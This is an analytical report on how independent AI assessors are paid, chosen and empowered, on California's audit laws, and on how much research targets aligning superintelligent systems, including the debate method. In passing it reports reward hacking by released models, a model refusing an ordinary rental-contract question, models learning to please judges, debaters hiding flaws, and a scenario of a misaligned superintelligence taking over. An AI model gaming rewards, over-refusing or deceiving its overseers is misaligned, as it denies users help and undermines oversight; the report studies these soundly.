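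## Keeping assessors independent of the companies they assess

Anthropic and OpenAI invited in the assessors now working inside them, and most of those assessors hope to be invited back. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR described auditors as "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of California's new laws on AI auditors, worries about what evaluators avoid saying to keep their access. They tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

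An assessor can give in to this pressure without lying, for example by leaving an awkward question for next time or choosing a milder word. The strength of the pressure depends on who pays her, who chose her, who can edit her report, where she hopes to work next, and whether anyone will act on what she finds.

### Who pays

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay its own assessor. California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, allows this at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a pass, but an assessor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the company.

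Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an extreme form of that problem. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while checking its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Fraud on that scale is rare, but Koivula and Tlaie add that empirical studies of financial auditing have found a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management when auditors have such incentives.

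An assessor who refuses fees may still depend on the company for computing power. OpenAI paid for about $400,000 worth of AI model credits used in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators could hardly have read all the material without those credits, and a less cooperative company might have offered a tenth as much.

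The alternatives have weaknesses of their own:

| Who pays | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The company assessed | Funding grows with the work; needs no new institution | The assessor wants to keep the client |
| Philanthropists | The assessor needs no fee from the company | Donations are unpredictable, and donors may have ties to developers |
| A pooled industry fund | No company pays or picks its own assessor | Companies can leave a voluntary fund or try to influence the people who run it |
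| Government | Assessors needn't please the company to get paid | Budgets depend on politics, and taxpayers pay to test private products |
| Insurers | They lose money if an assessor misses a fault | They may be unable to cover a catastrophe |

Philanthropy now pays for much of this work. Assessors funded this way don't need fees from the companies they assess, but they may still share a funder with them. An adviser to the campaign group ControlAI points out in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* that Open Philanthropy helped to fund Apollo Research at its start and had also funded OpenAI.

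Koivula and Tlaie favour a pooled fund, into which each large developer would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the assessors. They estimate the contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the smallest contribution would roughly cover a $1 million audit of each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, so the developers can easily afford the fund. Getting rivals to agree on who runs it, and stopping a company from leaving after a bad report, is harder. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

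The history of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies suggests that inspections can be sound even when the inspected industry pays for them. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, and TÜV bodies now inspect products from cars to medical devices. The boiler owners paid collectively, so no single owner could easily threaten to take his business elsewhere. Because the association also insured the boilers, it had a financial reason to find weak ones before they burst.

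AI insurers would have the same incentive for ordinary losses, and could charge companies less if they passed a credible assessment. But a boiler explosion damages one brewery, while an AI disaster could hit thousands of an insurer's customers at once and bankrupt it. An insurer that expects to go bankrupt in any catastrophe has little reason to pay to find out how likely one is. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that insurance works only if the law is clear about who is liable for harm from AI. Insurers could therefore help pay to assess the risks of hacking or fraud, but someone else will probably have to pay to assess the worst risks.

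### Who chooses the assessor

A company that can choose its assessor can pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top AAA rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that the agencies were acting rationally. Strict agencies would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

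If companies can shop around for an assessor, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety, even when every assessor is honest. In the earlier example, a good assessor passed 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, so a pass raised the probability of safety from 80 per cent to about 95. Suppose there are five such assessors who make independent mistakes, and a company approaches them in turn until one passes its system. An unsafe system has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of passing, and a safe one is almost certain to pass. A pass then raises the probability of safety to only 86 per cent. Companies could fix most of this problem by disclosing every assessor they approached and what each one found.

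Another remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the assessor. The expert group that advised California's governor in November recommended that the state consider assigning assessors to companies. Koivula and Tlaie would leave the choice to their fund. They would also require assessors to leave a company after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must.

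Rotation would be difficult in AI at present. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic learning how the company works, and a successor would have to learn the same things again. There are also so few capable assessors that each would soon return to the company it first assessed. In an open letter in September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators instead asked companies to admit several assessors and give them all the same access as the companies' own safety staff. One assessor would then find it harder to stay quiet about something that another might report.

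### Shares and future jobs

Many of the people who can test frontier models learned to do it at a frontier developer, and some still own shares they can't sell for years. If an assessor holds $2 million of a developer's shares and a damaging report would reduce their value by 5 per cent, publishing it would cost her $100,000. Moving her to a rival's assessment doesn't fully solve the problem, because a damaging report on the rival may raise the value of her shares. It would be safer to keep her off assessments of any frontier developer until she has sold them.

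Future jobs at developers are harder to police because an assessor may not have applied for one yet. The ControlAI adviser lists several moves between assessors and developers. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. A reader replied that people in finance also move between regulators and banks, because few have the expertise. The conflict can still do harm, but a ban on everyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude people with that expertise, including METR's chief executive.

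California's AB 1405, signed on the same day as SB 813, sets mild rules on auditor independence. An early draft barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the version that passed only stops them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law also prohibits any financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's judgement. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that an auditing firm can't assign someone to an audit if they had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

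An auditor could therefore finish an assessment and start discussing a job with the company the next working day. A new organisation could do better by requiring a longer gap in its staff contracts, although it would probably have to pay staff more to accept it.

### Who decides what gets published

In autumn 2026 the debate over independence was mostly about publication. The September letter urged developers to use assessors who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Anthropic's chief executive had publicly argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by developers, and OpenAI had called for editorial independence, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. But in October both companies wanted significant control over the assessors' reports because they feared leaking trade secrets, Reuters reported.

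The Financial Express columnist compares the companies to a drug maker that funds a trial, picks the investigators, decides which results to publish, and then tells patients the trial was independent. He would let a company correct errors, supply more evidence and point out security risks, but not change the conclusion. He accepts that some things must stay secret, including details that would help criminals misuse a model, but a separate reviewer with security expertise would decide what to withhold. The public version would still include the assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and a note if the company disagreed.

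METR's later agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI give assessors part of this. But neither is known to include a separate reviewer, so each company is still the first to judge what counts as confidential.

Redactions are hardest to judge when the redacted details are also the evidence, as in METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic may have been right to call the details commercially sensitive, but readers who can't see them can't tell whether they are valuable or just embarrassing. A regulator could tell if it saw the full text, and California's expert group recommended that assessors give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026).

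California's existing laws do much less. SB 813 requires designated assessors to report every year on their methods and funding, and to explain any redactions, but it doesn't require them to publish what they found at a company. The summary of AB 1405 mentions a report to the audited company, but none to the public. For now, an assessor's right to publish depends almost entirely on her contract, so she should negotiate that right before starting work.

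### Who can act on a bad finding

An independent assessor with full publication rights may still achieve little if the company can ignore her findings. Developers disagree about how much power a bad finding should have. Anthropic proposes that government be able to block or deter a model's release if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. OpenAI would give government only an advisory role, according to *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a comparison by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes outside verification. A draft federal bill published in June takes a middle position. Assessors would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the company.

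Courts can be slow, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over just a few days in July, so a court order that took two weeks would have come too late. California's expert group wants state officials to be able to order an immediate shutdown if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

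Such a power needs limits because assessors make mistakes in both directions. The good assessor in the earlier example fails 10 per cent of safe systems and 80 per cent of unsafe ones. If 80 per cent of all systems are safe, a third of those she fails will be safe. Evidence of that quality would justify delaying a new model's release for a month, but not switching off a model that hospitals already depend on. A failed assessment should usually lead to a second one by a different team, with a shutdown only if the danger is too urgent to wait.

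### Independent verification organisations

The best-known plan for combining these choices is a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs). An unsigned outline published by the Minnesota House of Representatives and Scholl's account describe roughly the same steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as keeping a given risk below a set level.
2. It licenses private bodies that have enough expertise and independence from the industry.
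3. Each IVO works out technical tests of whether a system achieves those outcomes.
4. A developer volunteers and submits its system to one of the IVOs.
5. If the system passes, the developer gets a certificate, which may attract customers or give it some protection against lawsuits. The IVO can withdraw the certificate later.
6. The government takes away the licence of an IVO that loses its independence or certifies systems that fall short.

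Supporters like this plan because officials only have to define "safe enough", while competing experts find better ways to measure it. Officials then don't have to write technical rules that would soon be out of date.

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023 and have since updated it. In their version, according to Scholl, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer. In Fathom's version, the IVO can only refuse or withdraw the certificate. With no smaller penalty available, it may have to either ignore a minor failure or take a step that would probably lose it the client.

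Scholl objects that competition would push IVOs towards speed and low cost. They would test only for the minimum the government required, because anything more would be bad business. Property buyers often want strict fire codes because they don't want their building to burn down. But the buyer of an AI system doesn't bear most of the harm it could do, and might see a lenient certificate as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

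He also doubts that penalties would keep IVOs honest. FTX's accountants were fined only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Suppose an IVO would lose a client worth $1 million a year by being strict, and being lenient carries a 10 per cent chance of a $745,000 fine. The expected fine is $74,500, far less than the revenue it would lose in the first year by being strict. Arthur Andersen's customers abandoned it after Enron, but Scholl says governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. A state with only three or four capable IVOs would have the same reason to hesitate before revoking a licence.

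The last step has a further weakness when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Suppose the systems certified by a careless IVO have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those certified by a careful one have a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then 95 per cent for the careless IVO and 99.5 per cent for the careful one, so the government would very probably see no catastrophe from either. It would have to judge IVOs on how they work, for example by having a second team repeat some of their tests, and this requires some of the technical expertise that the government was supposed not to need under the plan.

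Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, defends the plan by arguing that IVOs working to government standards would help separate the facts about AI from political decisions about what to do. Scholl replies that vaccine safety is well established but still politically contested. Fathom's other defence is more convincing because it concedes part of the objection. Fathom says that verification should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary checks on lesser harms.

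Someone would still have to choose the IVO in the mandatory part. Scholl notes that random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient assessors, but would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the tests. A state could keep some competition, for its own approval instead of the developers', by assigning more work to IVOs whose findings held up when another team repeated their tests.

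### What the law requires now

California has gone a long way towards regulating assessors, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and an early draft was closer to Fathom's plan. Under that draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This weaker protection gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, but also less reason to look for a lenient assessor.

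The main measures stood as follows in late November 2026:

| Measure | Status | What it says about assessment |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Signed 9 September | The state must set criteria for IVOs; using one is voluntary |
| AB 1405, California | Signed 9 September | Auditors must register and meet standards of independence |
| California expert recommendations | Published 16 November, not binding | Licensed assessors would check developers throughout training and use |
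| EU code of practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Independent assessment in specified circumstances |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June | Federally licensed IVOs would monitor frontier models for catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress; a Democratic congressman called for a committee vote in September | Would put testing requirements into federal law |
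| White House accord | Signed by six developers in September | A voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator |

Other states have taken smaller steps. Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry.

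AB 1405 also applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a study like METR's of how fast Anthropic's research is going would probably fall outside it. Unregistered auditors can keep selling even the covered audits until January 2029. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought forward the start of the registry to 1 December 2027 and the deadline for the IVO criteria to 1 May 2027.

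The same order asked for the November recommendations, which would change much more. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Licensed private assessors are central to the plan, which isn't surprising because Hadfield was one of the four experts consulted. The state could revoke the assessors' licences. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

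The group suggested funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, which could work against the other recommendations. If companies paid for each audit, the surcharge would make every check beyond the legal minimum more expensive. A charge on developers' total spending could raise the same money without that effect.

Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention compulsory assessment in the statement CalMatters quotes. A law would have drawbacks too. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations assessed only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements would prevent testing done for show. Both could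 be right if the law set a demanding minimum and few companies did more.

### The case against evaluation as a whole

Some critics object to evaluation itself, however independent the assessors are, because they think it helps companies keep racing towards superintelligence. The ControlAI adviser argues that evaluation should get no more money and perhaps should stop. He says evaluations protect people only if someone has to act on them, and he knew of no model that a company had been forced to delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation. He also argues that the work draws talent and money away from the campaign for laws that would make evaluations useful.

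His second complaint is about the burden of proof. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so he thinks developers should have to prove that their research won't cause it. Evaluators let the research continue until someone outside the company shows that a particular system is dangerous. Evaluators can't show that a system is safe either, as the UK AI Security Institute says about its own tests, but their presence may still make a company look well supervised.

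One reader of the post went further, writing that even a true statement that a model can't yet cause some catastrophe could make an official complacent about the next model. Assessors can respond by putting an expiry date on a reassuring finding, as METR did when it limited its conclusion about rogue deployments to four weeks. If they published only alarming results instead, their findings would be no better as evidence than a company's selected good news.

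Other readers defended evaluators by arguing that laws and assessors need each other, since it is hard to pass a law requiring tests that nobody knows how to run. One compared AI with medicines in the United States, where drug makers did not have to prove that their products were both safe and effective until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker rules. California's SB 813 gives this argument some support. It directs the state to consult AI auditors and consider their existing standards, which the state could hardly do if neither existed.

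The claim that evaluation takes too many people away from advocacy looks weak. McAleese's 2025 count found about 31 people at METR and about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Apollo and the government institutes employ other evaluators, some of whom might have made unusually good advocates, but they can't account for most of the shortage of campaigners.

The complaint about the burden of proof is stronger, though it applies more to the current rules than to evaluation. A law could require a developer to make the case that its system is safe, and pay assessors to look for flaws in that case. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes closest to such a law. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they write those frameworks themselves and can weaken them.

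The critics are most clearly right about assessors who can reassure the public but can't get anyone to stop a release. A favourable report from such an assessor helps the company, and an unfavourable one may cause it only some embarrassment. Funders could ask each assessor they support to publish, six months after every serious finding, an account of who had the power to act on it and what they did.

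## How much work goes into aligning systems far more capable than today's

An independent assessor could find faults in an AI system but couldn't fix them, even if everyone obeyed her. If she reported that a very capable system was working against its developer, the developer would still need to know how to build one that didn't. Most alignment research is about today's models, and researchers disagree about whether its methods would work on a superintelligence. This gap is fairly small if they would, but it may be the largest on the longlist if they wouldn't.

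### Why it may be a separate problem

Developers train a model by rewarding good work, so somebody has to be able to tell good work from bad. People can still do this on most tasks, given enough time. As an invented example, suppose that half of a model's answers are good, and that the judges approve all of those and catch 95 per cent of the bad ones. About 5 per cent of the answers they reward are then bad. If the work becomes so difficult that they catch only 40 per cent of the bad answers, 37.5 per cent of the rewarded answers are bad, and the model learns to produce more like them. The same training method can therefore produce much worse results when only the judges' ability to follow the work has changed.

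Developers can use other models to help with the judging, and to some extent they already do. As people understand less of the work being judged, models supply more of the feedback that trains their successors, and errors in that feedback can go unnoticed.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), thinks much of what researchers have learned may not hold after this change. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that the evidence of good behaviour comes from models that are still below human level in many ways. He compares the problem to training a program to play the board game Go against an opponent of fixed strength. The program soon learns moves that work only against that opponent, and a stronger player beats it easily. A model trained for long enough against a human judge might likewise learn to please the judge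 instead of doing the work well.

The interviewer, Tom Reed, pointed out that if nobody can judge a model's work, this ought to hold back its abilities too, and keep it from becoming superhuman. Irving's answer is that developers can recover much more easily from a lack of ability than from wrong aims. While DeepMind was developing its Go program AlphaGo, one version seemed superhuman when it played against itself, but then lost badly to a person. The developers changed something and tried again. Developers eventually notice when a model lacks ability, because it is useless, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might take over before they could fix it.

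Irving illustrates this with a 20 per cent chance of each kind of failure per generation of models. Over five generations, a company would expect to waste one on a model that was no good. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be 67 per cent (1 − 0.8^5).

That calculation treats every alignment failure as fatal, which is the most questionable part of the argument. Failures so far have mostly been visible and small, and Irving accepts that developers don't get exactly one attempt. But he points to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Companies have tried hard to stop it, but their released models still do it. So developers can fail to fix a problem even when they can see it and have tried many times.

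### The case for present methods

According to Irving, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long taken the opposite view, that if a model is trained on plenty of good behaviour and then made more capable, the good behaviour will carry over to new situations. They were already arguing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019.

Irving's doubts come partly from experience. Around 2022, his colleagues at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed objected that Sparrow was weak by today's standards, and that a much more capable model would surely apply a rule against racism to poems too. Irving replied that Claude Fable had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook his question for some sort of cyberattack. That is a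 weak reply, because a model that is too cautious about a rental contract has still generalised its training in roughly the intended direction. His stronger point is that we can't rely on the fact that today's models generalise better, since none of them is superintelligent.

The step-by-step approach also has an easier target. A method only has to work for the earliest superintelligent systems, rather than for AI of unlimited ability, provided those systems then have time to work out how to align their successors. One reader made this distinction when commenting on *PSA*, a June 2026 post about how few people work on the problem. Much of the disagreement about present methods depends on which of these two targets people have in mind.

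Other readers disagreed about whether trial and error is good enough. One said that most branches of science and engineering, including early nuclear reactors, began that way and developed their theories later. Another replied that physicists couldn't calculate in advance how many new fissions each fission would cause, but they knew the reaction would grow exponentially if that number exceeded one. They had invented control rods before any reactor reached that point. Their trial and error was safe largely because they already knew which quantity to monitor.

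### The developers' plan

Irving describes the leading companies as all having some version of the same plan. They train each model to have a good character, use models to help supervise the training of more capable ones, and watch closely for bad behaviour so they can eliminate it. The companies differ in the details. Anthropic gives Claude general explanations of good behaviour and a few firm rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deferring to people.

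Irving agrees that this plan would work if it could run backwards. A perfectly aligned superintelligence could supervise the training of every model that came before it. In reality the weaker and less reliable models come first, so the plan depends on whether each one can make the next at least as good as itself. A simple equation shows what is at stake:

next model's flaws = r × this model's flaws + c

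Here r is how strongly a model's flaws affect its successor, and c is the number of new flaws that training adds each generation. Suppose c is 1. If r is 0.5 and the first model has 10 flaws, the next three models have 6, 4 and 3, and the number eventually settles at 2. If r is 1.2, perhaps because a slightly dishonest model rewards greater dishonesty in its successor, even a first model with 2 flaws leads to one with about 12 after five generations.

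People currently correct models between generations, which keeps r down. Nobody knows what r would be without these corrections. Unlike reactor physicists, alignment researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Real flaws would also not follow such a simple rule.

The evidence for the plan comes from current models, most of which behave acceptably most of the time. Irving also mentions an OpenAI paper which found that training on good behaviour in some areas improved behaviour in others. But researchers including Owain Evans have found that the reverse can happen too. A model they trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. Both results suggest that a model's traits are linked, so a little training can greatly improve or worsen its behaviour. Neither result shows what happens once people can no longer tell whether training has made a model better or worse. Irving thinks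 the plan could work but calls it "very dicey".

Outsiders can examine the plan more easily at some companies than at others. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) found public alignment agendas at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but none at OpenAI, where one researcher had given only his personal views. The review also lists assumptions behind the step-by-step approach, including that alignment is easier than building the relevant abilities and that models would find it hard to deceive people without practice. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the list can suggest questions to ask a company but doesn't establish what its staff believe.

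In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team dedicated to this problem, called Superalignment. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and set it a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. Leike went to Anthropic, where Arb Research lists him as head of a team on scalable alignment. The review found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI.

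### Almost nobody, or a few hundred people

In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett claimed in *PSA* that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that a large part of the AI safety field was. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group; probably Sequent (now Resolution), which its founders had announced the day before; and some scattered people at universities or working alone.

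They later called the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. They also added parts of Google DeepMind to the list. They said that neither of them worked on alignment themselves, and that they weren't necessarily criticising people who did other things.

The most important reply came from Paul Christiano, whose ideas guide ARC's research. He estimated that a few hundred people do what he would call direct alignment work. He includes research on supervising models, how their behaviour carries over to new situations, their inner workings, and provoking bad behaviour in tests, because many of the lessons will probably still matter for more powerful systems. Christiano stood to gain from the original claim, which put ARC at the top of a very short list, so his view that the list was too short deserves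 extra weight.

Christiano and the two authors mostly disagree about which work to call alignment, and their views are closer than their numbers. Christiano thinks researchers and funders undervalue foundational work and methods that would hold up at any level of AI ability, and that other methods have a real chance of failing if AI improves very quickly. The two authors accept that some work on current models might help with superintelligence.

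The table applies two definitions to the same groups. The narrow one covers only work aimed directly at superintelligence, and the broad one also includes research on aligning and understanding current models.

| Group | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| ARC and Resolution | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's theoretical work on agents | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's work on debate between models | Disputed | Yes |
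| Independent theorists | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers on models' inner workings and generalisation | No | Yes |
| Company staff who train current models to behave well | No | Many of them |
| Researchers on detecting and containing misaligned models | No | Disputed |
| Testers of dangerous abilities, and policy staff | No | No |
| Rough number of people | A few dozen | A few hundred or more |

The bottom row is uncertain under either definition. In 2025, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people at the companies worked "in some sense" on improving current models' behaviour step by step. Its estimates for eight lines of theoretical research add up to between 14 and 73 people, although some people probably work on more than one line. Those eight lines don't match the narrow definition exactly, and the estimates predate Resolution.

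Even the broad count depends on what the companies' staff are doing. McAleese counted only 105 safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the same year, so he would probably have called most of Arb's 500 ordinary developers. Someone who trains a chatbot to stop flattering its users, for example, may be learning how to supervise a superintelligence or may just be improving a product.

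A funder can avoid the argument about names by asking whether each project's result would still be useful if people could no longer judge the model's work. A method that needs a person to mark the final answer fails this test, but a study of how a model's honesty changes as its judges get weaker could pass, even if it uses only ordinary models. By this standard, the true number is between the two counts. Finding it would require interviewing the teams, because it can't be worked out from job titles.

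Irving says that the companies do hardly any theoretical work, because they have learned from decades of success to trust experiments. As chief scientist of Resolution, which is recruiting theorists, he has an interest in saying so. But *PSA* supports his claim, since the only company team it lists is Google DeepMind's.

### Money outside the companies

Until the middle of 2026, the best-known outside fund for alignment was AISI's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners brought the total to £27 million, and AISI named the first 60 projects to receive grants. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed the fund. The projects are in eight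 countries, according to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole fund went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. The teams include economists from Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. Two Stanford researchers are testing a way to make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

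Only part of the £27 million is for alignment in the narrow sense. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, which are to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Only the second goal concerns what a system aims to do, and some of that work may apply only to models like today's.

The fund had no shortage of interested researchers. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, asked 101 teams for full proposals and funded 60. Funding the other 41 at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. Expert reviewers turned them down, perhaps with good reason in many cases, but a funder who wants to support this work quickly could start by asking AISI which ones it would have liked to fund.

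AISI had planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. It still expected to offer other academic grants. By then Coefficient Giving had become the main source of money, with $160 million for Resolution and an initial $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Including the Alignment Project, the total is roughly $200 million, nearly four-fifths of it for Resolution.

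Nguyen and Barnett made their claim before Coefficient Giving announced those two grants, so it no longer describes the funding accurately. The number of researchers will take longer to rise. If Tsimerman's institute reaches its target of 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, it alone could double the number of people who work on the problem in the narrow sense, though most of the mathematicians will be new to it.

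## Research programmes a new alignment organisation can pursue

Nobody knows which approach to aligning a superintelligence will work, so a new organisation has to pick one or back several. Resolution, the best-funded newcomer, is backing several. Three of the most developed approaches are debate between models, singular learning theory and heuristic arguments. All three have some solid mathematics behind them, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold for a superintelligence.

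### What Resolution plans to do

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to AI. In its launch post, Resolution says it wants good reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence. It wants to predict when a training method will fail, instead of correcting bad behaviour after it appears.

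Resolution's launch post lists five areas of research: scalable oversight (methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable system), learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory, and the "personas" that models adopt. Resolution doesn't think any of its approaches is highly likely to succeed alone. If each of the five had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 41 per cent. But the chances probably aren't independent, because one wrong assumption about superintelligence could make several approaches fail together.

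Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, including a few research directors who choose their own projects and people. Of Coefficient Giving's $160 million, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. At the spending per person that AVERI planned, the base would support 80 people for nearly three years. But Resolution also expects to spend heavily on computing, because it wants AI models to do much of the research.

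It is too early to judge Resolution by its results. One recent paper on debate carries its name, but Irving did that work while he was still at AISI. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants Resolution to celebrate proofs that a method fails as much as proofs that one works. Mathematicians often do this, and a proof that debate can't work would be very useful. But if either result counts as success, a funder could struggle to tell whether the organisation is doing badly. Funders should therefore ask each team to name in advance the method it intends to prove sound or unsound, and a date for finishing.

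### Debate

In debate, one model gives an answer, a second model attacks it, and a judge who couldn't have found the answer alone decides who won. Developers would reward the winner, so the models should learn to give answers that survive attack.

Suppose the first model supports its answer with an argument of 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The model states what it has established by step 512. If the answer is wrong, there must be a mistake in at least one half, and the opponent picks a half that contains one. The model then states what it had established by the midpoint of that half, and the opponent picks again. After ten rounds only one step is in dispute, and the judge checks it. An argument of a million steps would need only 20 rounds.

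*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's software. The debaters might narrow their disagreement to which version of a code library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

In 2018, Irving and others proved that debate could, in principle, let a judge with limited time settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. This class covers everything a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. Without an opponent, the judge could settle only problems whose answers have a short proof. A chess-like game shows why the opponent helps. To prove without an opponent that a move wins, a player would have to cover every possible reply, and 20 turns with 30 options each make more than 10^29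 lines of play. A debate follows only one of these lines, because each side picks its own best move.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and real models don't. Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, found out why this matters at OpenAI, where she had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but she couldn't stop debaters from making false arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere.

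In the 1,024-step example, an opponent who has to guess which half contains the mistake has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. Otherwise, the judge sees a correct step and rewards the liar. The judge can't simply side with the opponent, who could raise the same doubts about a complicated argument that was true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer. The first model, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability that is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If neither side can find a fault, the estimator wins, so a muddled argument no longer helps the prover.

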